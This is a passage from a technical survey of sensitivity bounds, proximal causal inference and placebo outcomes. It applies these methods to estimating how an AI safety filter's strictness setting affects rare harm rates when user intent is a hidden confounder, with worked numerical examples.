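Earlier comparisons of observational estimates with experiments are a better benchmark for hidden confounding. In the Facebook advertising study, the median lift in page views was 83% from debiased machine learning and 29% from the experiments, which corresponds to a distortion by a factor of roughly 1.4 (1.83/1.29). If hidden confounding distorted the harm rates at two settings by that factor in opposite directions, it could cancel a twofold difference in harm, because 1.4 × 1.4 is about 2.

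An operator without such comparisons can report the value of Γ at which the conclusion fails and describe it in concrete terms. For the fourfold fall in the harm rate, the operator can ask the abuse team whether users who intend harm could be twice as likely as similar users to have the lenient setting and half as likely to have the strict one.

### Bounds that use the same limit

Bonvini and Kennedy derive bounds from the same density limit and estimate them by regressing a modified pseudo-outcome on the setting. For the upper bound, they multiply outcomes above a cut-off by Γ and those below it by 1/Γ, and for the lower bound they do the reverse. The cut-off is a quantile of the outcome, and the bounds can remain valid even if the analyst estimates it badly. They assume a continuous outcome and leave confidence intervals to future work. Neither gap matters much for a rare yes-or-no harm,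 because the formula reduces to the range from p/Γ to Γp and the analyst can rescale an ordinary confidence interval.

Jesson and colleagues also write their theory for continuous outcomes, and they get confidence intervals by refitting the models to resampled data. Applied to a rare yes-or-no harm, their formula gives a wider range, from about p/Γ² to Γ²p, so the fourfold fall would disappear at Γ = 1.41 instead of 2. The range is wider because the formula also allows the density for *harmless* conversations to differ from the overall density by the full factor. Harmless conversations make up nearly all traffic, so the two densities can't differ much, and the wider range is valid but more cautious than necessary.

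Jesson and colleagues used satellite data to study how airborne particles affect cloud thickness. Within the range of confounding they considered, the data were compatible with both a large effect and almost none.

### Letting the limit depend on the setting

Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen criticise models that use one number to limit the density ratio. If settings follow a bell curve whose centre depends on the hidden trait, for instance, the ratio has no limit in the tails, so no finite Γ holds at every setting. They compare two settings instead:

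1/Λ(t,t′) ≤ [f(t|x,u) / f(t|x)] / [f(t′|x,u) / f(t′|x)] ≤ Λ(t,t′)

The analyst chooses the function Λ, which can grow with the distance between the settings, as in Λ(t,t′) = λ^|t−t′|. If λ = 4 and the settings run from 0 to 1, a hidden trait can change the relative frequency of the two end settings by a factor of up to 4, but it can change the relative frequency of two settings 0.1 apart by a factor of only up to about 1.15.

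For rare harm, this means conversations that ran at t′ would have had a harm rate at t between p/Λ(t,t′) and Λ(t,t′)p. The analyst averages these limits over the logged settings. If the settings are spread evenly and λ = 4, the range in the middle of the scale is 0.72p to 1.44p. At either end it is 0.54p to 2.16p, because the logged settings are farther from t on average.

Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen provide doubly robust estimators with pointwise confidence intervals. They note that the theory can extend to yes-or-no outcomes, but their argument better fits a second version of the model, which directly compares two values of the hidden trait. In simulations with 5,000 rows, the estimated bounds had more smoothing bias than the ordinary curve. In their study of second-hand smoke and blood lead in 6,616 children, the bounds stayed close to the estimated curve at low exposure, even with strong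 assumed confounding, but widened at high exposure.

*Partial Identification of Dose Responses with Hidden Confounders* (Marmarelis, Haddad and colleagues, 2022) limits how quickly the logarithm of the density ratio can change with the setting. It also assumes hidden confounding has no influence at one anchor setting, usually zero. The ratio then lies between Γ^(−d) and Γ^d at a distance d from the anchor. On partly simulated data, the resulting bounds followed the true curve more tightly than those of Jesson and colleagues.

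The natural anchor for a safety filter is "off", but customers who deliberately switch a filter off may be unusually prone to harm, which would violate the anchor assumption. The method also defines its bounds using the outcome's probability density, which would have to be replaced with a probability for a yes-or-no label. Finally, the method approximates how outcomes vary near t, and a confidence interval would have to allow for the error in that approximation.

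### Bounds on the average slope

Jeffrey Zhang (2025), in *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect*, bounds a single number, the average effect of making every conversation very slightly stricter than it was. The limit on confounding has the same form as the one above, with Λ(t,t′) = e^(κ|t−t′|). Zhang derives a separate formula for yes-or-no outcomes. If every kind of conversation has a harm rate below 50%, the bounds are

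average slope ± κ × average harm rate in the log

The conclusion that strictness reduces harm holds until κ reaches the absolute value of the slope divided by the harm rate. In the earlier example, the harm rate falls to a quarter each time t rises by 0.2, so this ratio is 6.9. At κ = 6.9, a hidden trait can change the relative frequency of two settings 0.2 apart by a factor of 4, the same shift that erased the fourfold fall at Γ = 2.

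This method is the best match for a harm label, since it combines an explicit formula for yes-or-no outcomes with valid confidence intervals, including intervals that hold for a whole range of κ at once. Zhang smooths the formula to handle harm rates near 50%, then widens the interval to allow for the smoothing. This allowance is too large when harm is rare. With the smoothing used in the simulations, it is 1.4 percentage points times κ, while at a harm rate of 0.1% the bound itself needs only 0.1 points times κ. The analyst can leave out the smoothing if no kind of conversation has a harm rate near 50%. The average slope can hide a reversal, because falls in harm at some settings may cancel rises at others.

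### Bounds without overlap

Junzhe Zhang's October 2026 bounds do not require overlap and apply even at settings absent from the log. The analyst chooses two limits in advance, one on how quickly any hidden group's harm rate can change with the setting and one on how quickly its treatment density can change. Zhang proves that the bounds are sharp, meaning no narrower bounds follow from the same assumptions. The outcome needs only a known range, so a yes-or-no harm label qualifies. The bounds describe what an infinitely large log could establish, so an operator would have to add a margin for sampling error.

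These limits are a problem for rare harm because they are absolute rather than proportional to the harm rate. In the log with malicious intent, malicious users' harm rate falls from 10% to 5% between the two settings. If the settings are 0.2 apart, the limit on harm rates must allow a change of at least 25 percentage points per unit of t. Each conversation that ran 0.2 away from t can then add as much as 5 percentage points of uncertainty. If half the log is that far from t, this limit alone gives an upper bound of about 2.6%, although the logged harm rate is 0.13%.

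### Two proxies for the hidden confounder

Proximal causal inference aims to recover the harm curve itself instead of a range. It uses two kinds of variable that reflect the hidden confounder without measuring it exactly. *Debiased inference for proximal dose-response function* (August 2026) states what each must satisfy:

- A *treatment proxy*, Z, may be related to the setting. Among conversations with the same U, X and setting, it must be unrelated to harm.
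- An *outcome proxy*, W, may be related to harm. Among conversations with the same U and X, it must be unrelated to both the setting and Z.

In a deployment log, Z might be the reputation of the user's IP address, if a rule uses it to choose the setting. W might be a match with another company's list of abusive accounts, if the operator got the list too late for it to influence the setting. Simply adding both to X would remove only part of the bias.

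The log with malicious intent shows how the two work together. Suppose the list contains half of the malicious users and 1% of the others. Suppose also that, within the strict traffic, 10% of conversations from addresses with a bad reputation are malicious, compared with 1% of the rest. The analyst can't see intent, but can see these figures:

| Strict traffic | Share on the list | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
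| Bad reputation | 5.90% | 0.509% |
| Good reputation | 1.49% | 0.060% |

Reputation has no direct effect on harm, so the difference in harm must come from intent. Harm rises by 0.449 percentage points as the listed share rises by 4.41 points, which is 0.102 points of harm per point of listed share. At the strict setting, 2.55% of conversations are on the list, compared with 1.98% of the whole log. Correcting for this 0.57-point excess lowers the estimated harm rate at the strict setting from 0.168% to the true rate of 0.110%. The same correction at the lenient setting raises the estimate from 0.101% to the true rate of 0.220%.

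In general, the analyst looks for an *outcome bridge*, a function H whose average matches the average harm for every value of Z:

E[Y | Z, T, X] = E[H(W, T, X) | Z, T, X]

The harm curve is then β(t) = E[H(W, t, X)]. In the example, H is a straight line in W. A second function, the *treatment bridge* Q(Z, T, X), takes the place of the inverse weight. The August 2026 estimator combines them in a pseudo-outcome:

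Q(Z, T, X) × (Y − H(W, T, X)) + the average of H(W, T, X) over all W and X in the log, at the row's own setting T

The average of this quantity at t equals β(t) if either bridge is correct, just as the ordinary estimator needs only one correct model. The analyst fits both bridges with cross-fitting, regresses the pseudo-outcome on the setting and subtracts the estimated smoothing bias. This gives pointwise confidence intervals and bands for the whole curve, and the theory allows a yes-or-no outcome. An earlier proximal estimator (Wu et al., 2024) had no confidence intervals.

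The conditions on the proxies are hard to check because they involve U, which the log does not contain. If the reputation service and the other company's list draw on the same reports of abuse, W and Z are related for reasons other than intent. A bad reputation might also trigger a second safeguard that reduces harm directly. In either case, the method would return a biased curve that looks precise.

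The proxies must also vary enough with U, a condition called completeness. If U has a fixed number of categories, each proxy needs at least as many. A yes-or-no list can separate malicious users from benign ones, but it can't also separate curious, persistent and professional attackers from one another, and the operator doesn't know how many such groups exist. Weak proxies also magnify random errors. The calculation in the example divides by the 4.41-point difference in listed shares, so small errors would become large ones if that difference were close to zero.

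### Placebo outcomes

A placebo outcome, also called a negative control outcome, is something the setting cannot affect but a hidden confounder probably would. The analyst runs the same estimator with the placebo in place of harm. If the resulting curve varies by more than chance can explain, conversations at different settings must also differ in some other way.

The list of abusive accounts can serve as a placebo outcome if the setting could not have influenced who appears on it. In the log with malicious intent, 2.55% of strict conversations and 1.40% of lenient ones come from accounts on the list, although all the conversations have the same X. With about half a million conversations at each setting, chance can't explain that gap, so the operator would know not to trust the apparent rise in harm. An operator without such a list could use violations recorded before the current setting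 took effect, if they are not already in X.

Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen suggest that a placebo outcome can also help in choosing sensitivity limits. Here, users on the list are under-represented at the lenient setting by a factor of 1.42. This understates the factor of 2.47 for malicious users, because about half of the listed conversations come from benign users.

A flat placebo curve does not rule out confounding. If the list mostly contained spammers, and people seeking dangerous instructions were no more likely than anyone else to be on it, the listed share would be the same at both settings, but the harm curve would still slope the wrong way. The effects of two confounders can also cancel in the placebo curve but not in the harm curve, and if the placebo outcome is rare, there may be too few cases to detect a difference.
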